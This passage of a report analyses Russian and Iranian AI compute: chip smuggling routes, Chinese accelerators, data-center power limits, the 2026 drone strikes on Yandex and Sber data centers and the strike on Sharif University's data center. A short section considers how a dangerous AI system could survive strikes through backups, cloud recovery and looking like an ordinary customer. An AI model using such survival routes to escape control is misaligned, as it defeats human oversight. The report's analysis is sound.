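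No public source identifies the final users. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found that server parts commonly enter Russia through shell companies with no website or phone number. On paper the customers are mid-sized resellers, but the goods often go to better-known firms. Eight thousand H100s need about 10 megawatts, which an operator could spread over a few ordinary data centers without attracting attention. The chips could train the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example in a little over three weeks if they were in a single well-connected cluster, but they would mostly be useful for running models if they were scattered among many owners.

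American smuggling prosecutions are a poor guide to the supply of chips to Russia, because the large cases concern China and no comparable public case involves AI accelerators for Russia. In March 2026, prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia, according to Fortune (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

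The lack of criminal cases probably has more to do with jurisdiction than with the number of chips. Shreya bought the servers outside the United States, and its exports were legal in India. American prosecutors would have struggled to reach the people involved, so the United States used sanctions, which do not require a trial but are easy to get around. After it blacklisted two of Shreya's earlier Russian customers, the company switched to Main Chain and another importer, I.S LLC.

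### The fall in imports since 2024

Russia's imports of GPU servers seem to have dropped sharply. Parallel imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to tens in 2026, and delivery times rose from two months to six, according to figures from the Russian company Kodik in CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). The 2024 figure is consistent with the Indian shipments. The 2026 figure has no independent support, and it covers only parallel imports, so servers that entered under false descriptions might not be counted.

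Antipov (2026) reports in *Серверы с NVIDIA для российского ИИ подорожали до миллиона долларов* that a server with Nvidia AI chips now costs up to $1 million in Russia, and blames foreign restrictions and a worldwide shortage. That is almost four times the average price of Shreya's servers, although newer and faster models probably account for part of the difference.

The Russian government made the shortage worse in May 2026 by removing about two dozen computer brands from the list of goods open to parallel import, and data-center operators' costs rose. ServerNews' *Власти России собираются упростить импорт IT-оборудования для ЦОД* (2026) reported that by October the government was preparing to relax the rule. Some of the fall in imports may therefore be temporary.

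*Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) goes further than Kodik, stating that sanctions have halted Russia's imports of American chips for training AI models. The H200s at HSE University are an exception. Even tens of servers would contain several hundred accelerators, enough to run many copies of a mid-sized model.

Grey imports work less well for a very large cluster. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* argues that they leave Russia two or three years behind, because chips become hard to trace only once they are common. An order for 200,000 of the latest chips would attract the attention of sanctions enforcers. Shilov reported that a Russian project called Trusted Infrastructure proposed in 2023 to build up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. There is no public evidence that any of them exists. All ten would need at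 least twelve times as many H100s as Bloomberg found in the Indian shipments.

### Accelerators from China

VTB, another state-controlled bank, installed its first Chinese GPUs in March 2026, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips*, but has not named the maker or said how many it installed. Vadim Kulik, a senior VTB executive, said the chips performed reliably and needed only small changes to the bank's systems. The bank uses them for tasks such as recognising speech, analysing text and running generative models.

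Running finished models on Chinese chips is easier than training new ones. Most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips, and a training program has many more parts to adapt than a program that only produces answers. An engineer who knows how Russia's largest supercomputers were assembled told T-invariant that adding a ready-made model to a bank's systems was quite feasible, but creating a new one was much harder.

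Sber wants Chinese chips for GigaChat, its main language model. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said so on state television in May 2026, during President Putin's visit to Beijing. He also held talks in China about access to the most advanced Chinese chips. A person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive.

The chips Sberbank wants are most likely from Huawei's Ascend 950 family, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of the first version, the 950PR, in 2026, but Chinese internet companies want more than it can supply. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, ordered $5.6 billion worth, and Alibaba and Tencent are also large customers.

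Huawei cannot quickly make more AI chips. Its manufacturer, SMIC, has no access to the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print patterns on a chip. SMIC's older machines use light with a longer wavelength, so they have to print the finest layers in several passes. Each pass adds time and another chance of an error that ruins the chip. A processor takes about eight months to make, so an order Huawei accepts today will not add to this year's supply.

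Sber would also need two kinds of chip, the 950PR for inference and the 950DT for training. The 950PR is best at reading a user's prompt before the model starts to answer. The 950DT was not due until the last quarter of 2026. The Chinese government could still reserve some chips for Russia as a political favour, but there is no public evidence that it has.

### Why Russian factories cannot fill the gap

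Russia's most advanced chipmaking plan is for 65-nanometer production by 2030. The figure names a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same area. Nvidia's largest 65-nanometer graphics chip in 2008 had 1.4 billion transistors, while its H100 has 80 billion. A factory that met the Russian target could make useful controllers for cars or missiles, but matching the transistor count of one H100 would take dozens of its large chips, which would use far more power.

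A modern chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and has to sell worldwide to recover the money, which T-invariant considers impossible for Russia. It would also need equipment that Russia does not make and cannot legally buy from the leading supplier, the Dutch company ASML. Before invading Ukraine, Russia ordered chips from abroad, and a factory in Taiwan made even Russia's own Baikal processors.

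Sber has been buying into Russian chipmaking. In January 2026 it paid 27 billion roubles ($356 million) for 41.9 percent of Element, the country's largest electronics producer, which mainly serves defence and industry. It also planned to take over the chipmaker NM-Tech that October for up to 19 billion roubles, according to CNews' *В октябре Сбербанк выкупит зеленоградского производителя чипов «НМ-Тех»* (2026). Together the two deals would cost up to about $600 million, a small fraction of the price of one modern chip factory.

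Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin has said that Russia makes more than half of the server and storage equipment its data centers need. That may be true of cabinets and assembled servers, but The Insider found that leading Russian server suppliers depend on parts from Taiwan, China and South Korea. A server with a Russian label may therefore contain a foreign accelerator.

### Data centers, power and interest rates

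Russia has plenty of data-center capacity for its known accelerators. Its data centers drew about 2.6 gigawatts in April 2024, roughly 1 percent of the country's installed generating capacity, according to Computer Weekly's *In conflict*. The 8,000 H100s from India would need 0.4 percent of those 2.6 gigawatts. Most of that power goes to ordinary servers, so the total doesn't measure AI computing.

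Large new sites are harder to find. Gref has said that Sber needs a data center of at least 200 megawatts and ideally 300 to 400. A 200-megawatt site would power about 150,000 H100s. *Computer Weekly* reported that Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of free capacity left. Finding a suitable location for a 60-megawatt site can take three years.

Developers suspended 38 data center projects in Russia over three years, according to TechCentral.ie's *Russia shuts down 38 data centres due to energy crisis* (2026). The headline is misleading, because these were not working data centers. The projects represent 168.6 billion roubles of investment. Another 42 sites were under construction in mid-2026, and the volume of active construction had fallen by more than 41 percent since May 2023.

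Interest rates explain much of the decline. A Russian data center typically takes ten years to earn back its cost, or about 10 percent a year. Interest rates peaked at 21 percent and were still 14.25 percent in June 2026. A developer who borrowed the whole sum at that rate could not cover the interest. Commercial operators that rent out computing power rely heavily on loans, while a state bank or ministry that considers a site important can build at a loss.

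Electricity supply is the other obstacle. The Moscow region has 75 percent of Russia's commercial data center capacity, and new grid connections there have become almost impossible to get. A national energy plan suggests the city could be short of 1.6 gigawatts by 2030 and 4.2 gigawatts by 2042. At Sber's AI conference in November 2026, Putin named electricity, power grids and complex components as bottlenecks.

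### Chinese tenants in Siberia

Siberia has cold air, large hydroelectric dams and power freed from mining. In *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub*, Aris (2026) puts the monthly cost of running a 10-megawatt server farm there at about $475,000, compared with more than $1.1 million in Shanghai. The article gives little evidence for its claim that China is the biggest customer. It reports that Chinese car makers in Russia have increased their spending on Russian cloud services thirteenfold, but doesn't give the starting amount. It says only that Alibaba and Tencent are exploring the market.

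Cheap electricity also matters less for AI accelerators than for ordinary servers. At the prices Aris gives, moving an H100 from Shanghai to Siberia would save about $1,000 a year, or roughly 3 percent of the chip's price. That might not make up for the risks of operating in a country under sanctions and at war. Companies have a stronger reason to keep servers in Russia, because Russian law requires them to store Russian users' personal data in the country.

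Chinese tenants could still improve Russia's access to computing if they brought their own accelerators, because the government could demand time on chips in Russian buildings or seize them. No public source reports such an arrangement.

### Computing in Kazakhstan

Russian companies may be able to use Nvidia's newest chips without importing them. In October 2026, Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh financial group, announced a $2 billion "Sovereign AI Hub" and said it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. With the usual eight chips per server, the first cluster would have up to 2,400 B300s, equal to about 5,500 H100s, or three times the total for Russia's seven published clusters.

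A new Russian decree lets companies use data centers abroad if the security services approve. On 26 November, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Putin in Moscow that Sber and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market. Neither company has said whether it will move any services abroad, and there is no public evidence that either has booked time at the hub. Freedom Holding's founder, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties with Russia, so he may not want Russian customers.

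The law leaves some room for such a deal, because the European ban on AI computing for Russia does not bind Kazakh firms and the American cloud ban covers only certain kinds of software. But Freedom Holding has only announced its first order and would need Nvidia's cooperation to fill the rest of a $2 billion site. Washington could threaten to stop those deliveries if Russian customers used the hub.

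Like the servers that North Koreans rent abroad, an AI system in Kazakhstan would be easier for outsiders to stop than one in Russia. Russian users would again depend on foreign suppliers, as Sber did before the war, when a gateway connected Christofari to extra computing power in Microsoft's cloud.

### How good are Russia's own models?

Sber presents GigaChat as a serious competitor that is slightly behind. It launched GigaChat Ultra, with a new reasoning mode, in March 2026 and unveiled further versions in November. In June, Gref said Russia trailed China in AI by six to eight months and called this "not critical", according to RIA Novosti's *Греф рассказал о темпах развития ИИ в России* (2026). In September he said Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the gap would persist.

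Herman Gref blamed a shortage of computing power for Russian AI models' lag behind Chinese ones. He said the winners were those who could run many experiments in parallel, according to Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*. In his view, Chinese companies do not face the same limit, Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026) reported.

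Kiselev (2026) is much more critical in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*. He describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. He blames Russia's lag in AI mainly on weak property rights and concentrated political power, which discourage private investment, and adds that sanctions and the emigration of specialists have widened the gap. His best example is Nebius, the Dutch-based company of Yandex's founder Arkady Volozh, which won a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing, something a company based in Russia could not have done.

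Gref and Kiselev could both be right, since GigaChat could be half a year behind Chinese models in quality and still have almost no customers abroad. Gref cited "all estimates" for the six-month gap without naming one, and he has an interest in making it sound small. Kiselev does not compare the models' performance. The hardware evidence supports Gref's explanation better than his estimate, since a company with a few thousand older accelerators can try far fewer ideas than a Chinese rival with hundreds of thousands.

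Most Russian buyers want hardware to run AI models, not to train a leading one. In interviews with large customers and manufacturers between July and September 2026, CNews' *Что происходит на российском рынке ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026) found that most customers wanted balanced systems for running models and AI agents rather than the biggest GPU clusters. They do not have to use a Russian model such as GigaChat, because many of the strongest Chinese models have open weights. A Russian company or agency with a few suitable servers can download one that is ahead of anything Russia has trained.

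## The 2026 drone strikes on Yandex and Sber data centers

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit five data centers in Russia, including two that housed all three of Yandex's AI clusters. The attacks cut off services that millions of people used and forced Yandex to move the clusters, although the company says the machines survived.

### Five strikes in eleven days

Russia attacked Ukrainian data centers first. From 23 September, its forces damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, some more than once, according to *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026) by Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet. The Russian defence ministry claimed that the sites processed intelligence data for Ukraine's armed forces. The attacks continued in October. On 19 October, the Ukrainian operator Datagroup said that a ballistic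 missile had left one of its Kyiv data centers beyond repair, according to Antoniuk's *Russian social media giant VK faces disruptions after data center drone strike* (2026).

Ukraine's first strike came on the night of 8 October in Sasovo, a town southeast of Moscow. Yandex's data center there occupies former premises of Sasta, a machine-tool plant that works for the defence industry, so outsiders could not tell at first whether the drones were aimed at the data center or the plant. That evening President Volodymyr Zelensky called the strike retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, according to *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner* (Feoktistov, 2026). Ukraine had already been striking infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on, but Benson (2026) notes in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that the campaign had not included data centers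 before.

| Date in October | Place | Owner | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Fire, all operations halted |
| 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules knocked out |
| 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | All operations halted |
| 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sber | Damage to a building under construction |
| 18 | Leningrad region | VK | Damage of unknown extent |

The Balakovo attack killed a woman in the city and damaged several homes. Photographs suggest it also damaged the data center and a hangar about 200 meters away, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center, under construction* (2026). The center was to be Sber's largest, with about 120,000 servers. The Insider gives early 2027 as the completion date, while The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026) gives 2030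 and a cost of 122.2 billion roubles ($1.4 billion). The dates may refer to different stages. Russian state media had reported that the country's biggest supercomputer would start operating there in 2027, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

Sber said that all its services were running normally. Its data center was unfinished and ran few services, so the lack of disruption is weak evidence that the state-controlled bank protects its sites better than Yandex does, as some Russian commentators concluded.

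VK, which runs Russia's largest social network, also denied any effect on its services. But monitors found that its connectivity fell to 56 percent of its normal level during the incident, although Antoniuk cautions that the strike may not have been the cause.

### Yandex's supercomputers

The Chervonenkis and Lyapunov clusters were at Sasovo, and the Galushkin cluster was at Vladimir. Together the three have 3,776 A100s, equivalent to about 1,190 H100s, or two-thirds of the computing power of Russia's seven published clusters.

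On 26 October Yandex announced that none of its three supercomputers had suffered damage. It had removed them from their old locations and was setting them up at new ones, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The claim is plausible. Open-source analysts estimated that fire destroyed one-third of the Sasovo center, so both clusters there could have escaped damage. Moving them was also feasible, because 3,776 chips fill 472 servers, which a few heavy trucks could carry.

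A headline on *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the machines as damaged. Yandex is better placed to know, but it has customers and shareholders to reassure. On the scale of evidence set out earlier, the machines' survival is reported rather than documented.

The strikes took all three clusters out of use, even if every chip survived, because the buildings housing them shut down. Yandex was still installing the clusters elsewhere on 26 October and gave no date for finishing. It therefore lost its main machines for training models for at least two weeks, and probably longer.

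Losing the chips would have been far worse. Matching the three clusters would have taken about 150 eight-chip H100 servers, which could have cost up to $150 million at the highest price reported in Russia in 2026. Recorded parallel imports had fallen to tens of GPU servers by then, so replacing the clusters could have taken more than a year's supply.

### Outages and lost data

The strikes on Yandex disrupted taxis, car-sharing, food delivery, maps, email and streaming, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Some users of Yandex's payment service could not access their money. Many other organisations kept their data with Yandex, so the failures spread to banks, shops, news sites, Russian Railways and several regional governments. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) also lists Pulkovo airport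 in St Petersburg and glucose-monitoring services for people with diabetes among those affected.

The outages also left people in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan unable to order taxis or food through Yandex, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems.

The strikes may also have stopped some hostile activity. Cybersecurity specialists said that traffic from Russian bots fell to 49 percent of its usual level afterward. If the figure is right and the strikes caused the fall, about half of the traffic continued even though Ukraine had knocked out much of Russia's most important cloud provider.

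The damaged sites accounted for roughly 11 percent of Russia's data-center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The newspaper links the figure to an article from 12 October, so it appears to cover only the three Yandex sites. The Russian business daily Kommersant cited experts who expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months. Experts in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) thought restoring the infrastructure could take months or years. Yandex withdrew its annual revenue forecast at the end of October.

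By 10 November Yandex had restored access to 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. The remaining 2.84 percent is permanently lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) puts the loss at perhaps 100,000 terabytes, treating the 2.84 percent as a share of everything in Yandex's cloud. The Moscow Times treats it as a share of the data that the strikes affected, which would make the loss smaller.

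Amazon fared worse after Iran attacked its data centers in the Gulf in the spring of 2026. It permanently lost the customer data stored in Bahrain and in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates. Six months after the attacks, it was still trying to recover data from the other two zones, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*.

### Why the damage spread and services returned

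Attacks on three of Russia's nearly 200 data centers disrupted daily life across the country, partly because of its dependence on Yandex. A shop that keeps its own website running can still lose sales if its payments, maps or login system run on Yandex's servers.

Yandex had also prepared for a smaller emergency, with regular drills in which it switched off one of its six data centers and moved the work to the other five. Six equal sites, each running at five-sixths of capacity, could lose one and still handle all the work, with no capacity to spare. If they lost two, the remaining four could handle only four-fifths of it. Yandex lost Sasovo and Vladimir completely, and part of Kaluga. After the third strike it put its cloud platform into emergency mode, which the analyst Eldar Murtazin took to mean that it had no spare capacity left.

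Yandex's customers had few alternatives. The company advised them to use three Russian competitors, but Feoktistov cites an industry source who estimates that 80 to 90 percent of Russia's commercial data-center capacity is in the European part of the country, mostly around Moscow and St Petersburg. Russia's ban on storing citizens' personal data abroad also limited what Yandex could move to the servers it has had in Kazakhstan since 2024, and the decree that eased the use of foreign data centers came later.

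Most services were nonetheless back by 11 November. Three of Yandex's data centers had escaped attack, and part of the one in Kaluga still worked. A taxi app can run on any suitable server if copies of its software and data survive, and nearly all the data survived. Ukraine also seems to have stopped striking Yandex after 11 October, since Meduza still counted three damaged sites a month later. Murtazin had warned that another strike would deepen the crisis, so services might not have recovered so quickly in a longer campaign.

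### The Russian response

To make its sites harder to find, Yandex blurred them on its own online maps and took down its web page about the supercomputers, although an archived copy remains. It has since opened cloud zones at undisclosed locations and made backups the default for customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. On the day of the third strike, it changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for drone and missile attacks.

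Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, called the attacks "unprecedented" and said that the defence ministry would help protect Yandex's other facilities. Owners are also under pressure to help protect their facilities, because an August decree lets the state take over the administration of poorly protected ones.

Air defence can reduce the damage but is unlikely to stop every drone. The regional governor said defenders destroyed 95 drones over the Leningrad region on the night of the VK strike, according to *В VK сообщили об атаке беспилотников на дата-центр компании в Ленобласти* (Иванчин, 2026) from the state news site Vesti. The data center was still hit. Ukrainian drones have also got through the three rings of air defence around Moscow. Giving every data center similar protection would take equipment away from refineries, power stations and military bases, which Ukraine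 also attacks.

In *Ordinul dat de Putin după ce dronele ucrainene au început să lovească*, the Romanian site HotNews reported that in early November President Putin ordered the owners of private data centers to reserve 10 percent of their capacity to help keep the country's IT infrastructure running (Stan, 2026). In theory, that would nearly cover another loss of 11 percent. But most private capacity is in the same part of Russia as the sites Ukraine hit, and ordinary spare servers cannot replace AI accelerators.

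The evidence for a move underground is much weaker. *Từ sân khấu Robot múa ballet đến kế hoạch giấu trung tâm* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese technology site GenK, refers in its headline to a plan to hide data centers in Siberian mines. The headline is not enough to establish that the Russian government has adopted such a plan, let alone begun work. A mine would protect servers from drones with small warheads, and the Kuzbass coalfield in Siberia is more than 3,000 kilometers from Ukraine. However, the mine's power lines, cooling equipment and entrances would still be exposed on the surface.

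### Are data centers lawful targets?

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which allows attacks only on military objectives. Under Article 52, a building or other object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A commercial data center can therefore become a military objective if an army uses it. The attacker must still refrain if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain.

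The Russian defence ministry's claim about intelligence data addresses the first condition, but it would have to be true of each site that Russia attacked. Ukraine's stated reason, retaliation, cannot justify a strike on its own because Article 52 also forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would have to show that the Russian sites served a military purpose. It could point to the defence work at the plant beside the Sasovo center. The strike on Balakovo would be harder to justify because the center was not yet operating, so the argument would have to rest on its intended use.

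Lawyers also disagree about lost data. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records the majority view among its experts that data is not an "object" under these rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that essential civilian data needs the same protection as paper files. The dispute affects whether the loss of customers' files counts as civilian harm, but the burnt buildings and servers count either way.

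A country at peace with Russia would first need a legal basis for a strike. The UN Charter forbids the use of force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, which Russia can veto. A government that wanted to bomb a dangerous AI system there would therefore have to argue that the system's actions amounted to an armed attack.

### What it took to reach the machines

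Ukraine had been at war with Russia for more than four years when it struck Sasovo, so the attack carried far less risk than it would have for a country at peace. Ukraine also had many long-range drones. The five sites are roughly 300 to 850 kilometers from Ukrainian-held territory, measured on a map.

The targets were easy to identify. Yandex had published the names and specifications of its supercomputers, and employees had shown off the Sasovo center's equipment a month before the attack. Information about dozens of other Russian data centers is still public. An AI system in an unmarked building, or on a few rented servers among thousands, would be much harder to find.

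The strikes quickly stopped Yandex's clusters but affected only part of Russia's AI hardware. Sber's Christofari Neo, for example, is in Moscow, and there is no report that it was hit.

Destroying a particular AI model would be harder still. Even if Yandex lost 100,000 terabytes, enough for about 700,000 copies of the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier examples, one backup elsewhere would have preserved the model. A cloud company's recovery work could also help a dangerous system survive. When Yandex moved its customers' work to undamaged sites, it had an incentive to restart as much as it could, and the operator of such a system would have benefited too if they looked like an ordinary customer.

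An attacker would also have to accept harm to the data center's other users. Ukraine could not have stopped one customer's model at Sasovo without interrupting payments, email and perhaps medical monitoring for people with no connection to that model.

A second attack on the same clusters would be harder because Yandex has not published their new addresses, and satellites have a poor chance of detecting data centers that small. If all three use power at Chervonenkis's rate, they draw about 1.4 megawatts together.

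## Iran's national AI platform and the strike on Sharif University

Iran has less known AI hardware than Russia, and it is less well documented. The government's main AI project depended on a data center at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which a US-Israeli airstrike wrecked in early April 2026. Officials had also promised a national GPU farm, a data center filled with graphics processors, but their announcements didn't specify the model or number of chips.

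### Plans for a GPU farm

The farm was a project of Hossein Afshin, Iran's vice president for science, technology and the knowledge-based economy. He initially promised the country's first GPU data center by 2025, though Data Center Dynamics noted that the GPUs it might use were unclear. He later said Iran's most advanced GPU system would be working by May 2025, mainly for private companies and universities, according to CISTC's *Iran vice president for science says cabinet drafting charter*.

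In February 2025 one of Afshin's assistants, Mojtaba Alizadeh, changed the plan to three GPU farms, in Tehran, on Kish Island in the Gulf and in other provinces. The first was to open at a university in May, and all three were to be running by June. The Kish farm would be among the best equipped and would serve the oil industry, according to ANA's *Iran to Launch 3 GPU Farms to Develop AI* (2025).

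Iran was at war with Israel for twelve days that June. In August Afshin said the equipment had been bought and would be online by late September, with perhaps a slight delay "due to the country's circumstances", according to Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*. ANA's August 2025 report gave early October. The Iranian month of Mehr begins on 23 September, so both dates may translate the same phrase.

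Afshin's statement that Iran had the equipment is the firmest claim in the series, but he was defending a late project and did not describe what he had bought. It is unclear whether any of the three farms opened before the next war began on 28 February 2026. The farms rank as "announced" on the scale of evidence set out earlier.

### The platform prototype

Work on Iran's national AI platform began in October 2024, and Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei saw a demonstration in January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations*. The government unveiled a prototype on 15 March 2025. Nearly 100 researchers and other experts had worked on it, according to Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025). Its creators said it included GPU-based hardware, language models, models that handle more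 than text, AI agents and applications for various industries.

Officials described the platform as open source. That could mean the team published its own code, built on open-weight models from abroad, or both. Sharif's president, Massoud Tajrishy, later said the university had spent two years training models in Persian. The team probably did at least some of this by fine-tuning a foreign open-weight model, which is cheaper than training one from scratch.

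The platform was also meant to keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet. Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads a research institute for information technology, said it did not depend on any foreign company's servers and that users would reach it over the domestic network. That would require both the model weights and the chips to be in Iran. The prototype is therefore better evidence of working accelerators than the promises about GPU farms, although a demonstration can run on a single server. That the platform uses some GPUs counts as reported, but their number and model are unknown.

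The platform's final version was due in March 2026, after a test phase, limited access for experts and technology companies, and a public trial. By then Iran was at war again. Hossein Asadi, a computing center director who helped lead the project and represented Sharif in it, had said at the unveiling that Iran did badly on AI indicators compared with the rest of the region.

### Research supercomputers

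Iranian universities also run general scientific computers. NHPCC, a computing center at Isfahan University of Technology, lists a cluster called Panthera with 84 nodes, 5,632 AMD processor cores and a speed of 2.24 petaflops. The cores alone would reach only about 0.3 petaflops at 64-bit precision, so most of the speed probably comes from GPUs.

How useful Panthera would be for AI depends on the numerical precision of the operations counted in the 2.24 petaflops. If they are 64-bit operations, supplying the missing speed would take 100 to 200 A100s, or about 30 to 65 H100-equivalents, depending on which of the A100's two 64-bit modes is used. If they are 16-bit operations, the whole cluster equals little more than two H100s.

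Panthera's internal network would limit it further. The nodes exchange data over gigabit links, while a modern training cluster typically gives each H100 a link 400 times as fast. When several nodes train one model together, they must combine their corrections to the weights after each step. For a model with 7 billion weights, the corrections fill about 14 gigabytes, which take nearly two minutes to cross a gigabit link, so the chips would be idle most of the time. Panthera could run separate copies of a small model much more efficiently than train a large one.

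Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran has a supercomputing center that dates from 2001 and runs a service called Simorgh. The center rents out GPUs over the internet and develops language models, according to the university's *The High Performance Computing Research Center (HPCRC)* (2025). When Iran unveiled the Simorgh supercomputer in 2021, its announced speed was 0.56 petaflops, about a fortieth of what Yandex's Chervonenkis scored that year.

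| Machine or project | Known hardware | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Three national GPU farms | None | Announced |
| National AI platform at Sharif | GPUs of unknown type and number | Reported |
| Panthera, Isfahan | 84 nodes, 5,632 AMD cores, GPUs of uncertain number | Reported |
| Simorgh, Amirkabir | GPUs of uncertain type and number | Reported |

These four entries aren't enough to estimate a national total. They suggest that Iran had tens or hundreds of accelerators for research rather than many thousands, but the army and the intelligence services may have machines they don't disclose.

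### How chips reach Iran

Iran has to import its accelerators. Afshin has said the country is setting up local chip production through the Sahand National Project, but Data Center Dynamics found little information about it. According to Iran International's summary of a European Union report, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the main source of hardware for Iran's AI development, followed by China, Turkey and India.

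Iran gets some American electronics through the UAE, where trading companies buy them as ordinary customers and re-export them without a licence.

American cases from 2025 show this pattern for other electronics. On 1 April the US Treasury sanctioned a network of companies and people in Iran, the UAE and China for buying drone parts. In July prosecutors announced the arrest of the head of a Tehran engineering company. They accused him of using two front companies in the UAE to send computer processors and railway signalling equipment to Iran. Neither case involved AI accelerators. The American sanctions campaign against Iran in late 2026 has concentrated on oil.

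Some accelerators must have got through, because the platform has GPUs. A shipment for a university could be very small. Sixteen accelerators fit in two servers, which are harder to spot among ordinary computer imports than the thousand or more servers that an Indian drug company sent to Russia.

The 2026 war probably made the Emirati route harder to use. Iran fired drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American forces, and its attacks hit Amazon's data centers in the UAE. Emirati officials now have a much stronger reason to scrutinize traders who supply Iran, and they also want to keep their own access to American chips. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE is revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI data center project because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The revised project will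 still need accelerators on a scale that only American companies can easily supply.

The later American blockade added a risk for sea cargo, but Turkey has a land border with Iran, and a few crates can travel by air. The likely result is higher prices and more use of the Turkish and Chinese routes, but this is conjecture because nobody has published figures for chip shipments to Iran before or after the war.

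### The strike on Sharif

The strike came in the last days of a 40-day war. An open letter from Sharif University of Technology (2026) dated it to the early hours of Monday 6 April, as did Iranian state media, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The Turkish agency Anadolu said it happened on Sunday evening, as cited in The Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes*. Time zones may explain the difference, since 2 a.m. on Monday in Tehran was 6:30 p.m. on Sunday in Washington. The university's version is more reliable. The Caspian Post's article also misnames the university's president.

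The strike targeted the university's Information and Communication Technology Center. State media said it also damaged a mosque and laboratories. Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, accused the United States of dropping a bunker-buster bomb, but an accusation by a government at war does not establish what weapon was used or which of the two attackers used it.

According to Anadolu, the data center supported the national AI platform and thousands of other digital services. In Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*, Tajrishy said that Sharif served hundreds of companies. A student who worked at the center told Hearst (2026), in *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*, that it was developing data services for universities across the country and had no military connection.

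The university says it lost servers, other digital infrastructure and decades of research data. Tajrishy said the "entire infrastructure" had been destroyed, while the student said most of the equipment was gone. An economics professor told the Associated Press that all the university's web services were down, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026). Teaching had already moved online because of the war, and nobody reported casualties on campus. Visits by journalists and matching accounts from independent witnesses document the destruction of the data center, but no one has published an inventory of the lost machines.

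In June Tajrishy put the university's war losses at about $48.8 million, according to *Ирандагы Шариф университети согуштан 48 млн долларга зыян тартканын билдирди* from Azattyk, Radio Free Europe's Kyrgyz service. At the $270,000 that the Indian exporter charged for an eight-chip server, that sum would buy about 180 servers with 1,450 H100s. This is a rough upper limit on the number of chips lost. The real number must have been far lower, because the estimate also has to cover buildings and laboratories.

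The New Arab reported that Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian academic institutions. According to Al Jazeera, neither attacker had given an official reason for hitting Iran's main universities. Tajrishy thought the purpose was to stop Iran from acquiring AI. Sharif has military links, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan have sanctioned it over missile and other military projects.

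Those links do not settle whether the strike was lawful. Iran, Israel and the United States have not ratified Additional Protocol I, but most lawyers regard its definition of a military objective as binding on every state. Under that definition, work for the defence ministry elsewhere on the campus would not be enough to make this data center a military objective. In *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, Ramezani (2026) argues that the war is destroying the idea that universities, as civilian institutions, are off limits.

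### Rebuilding

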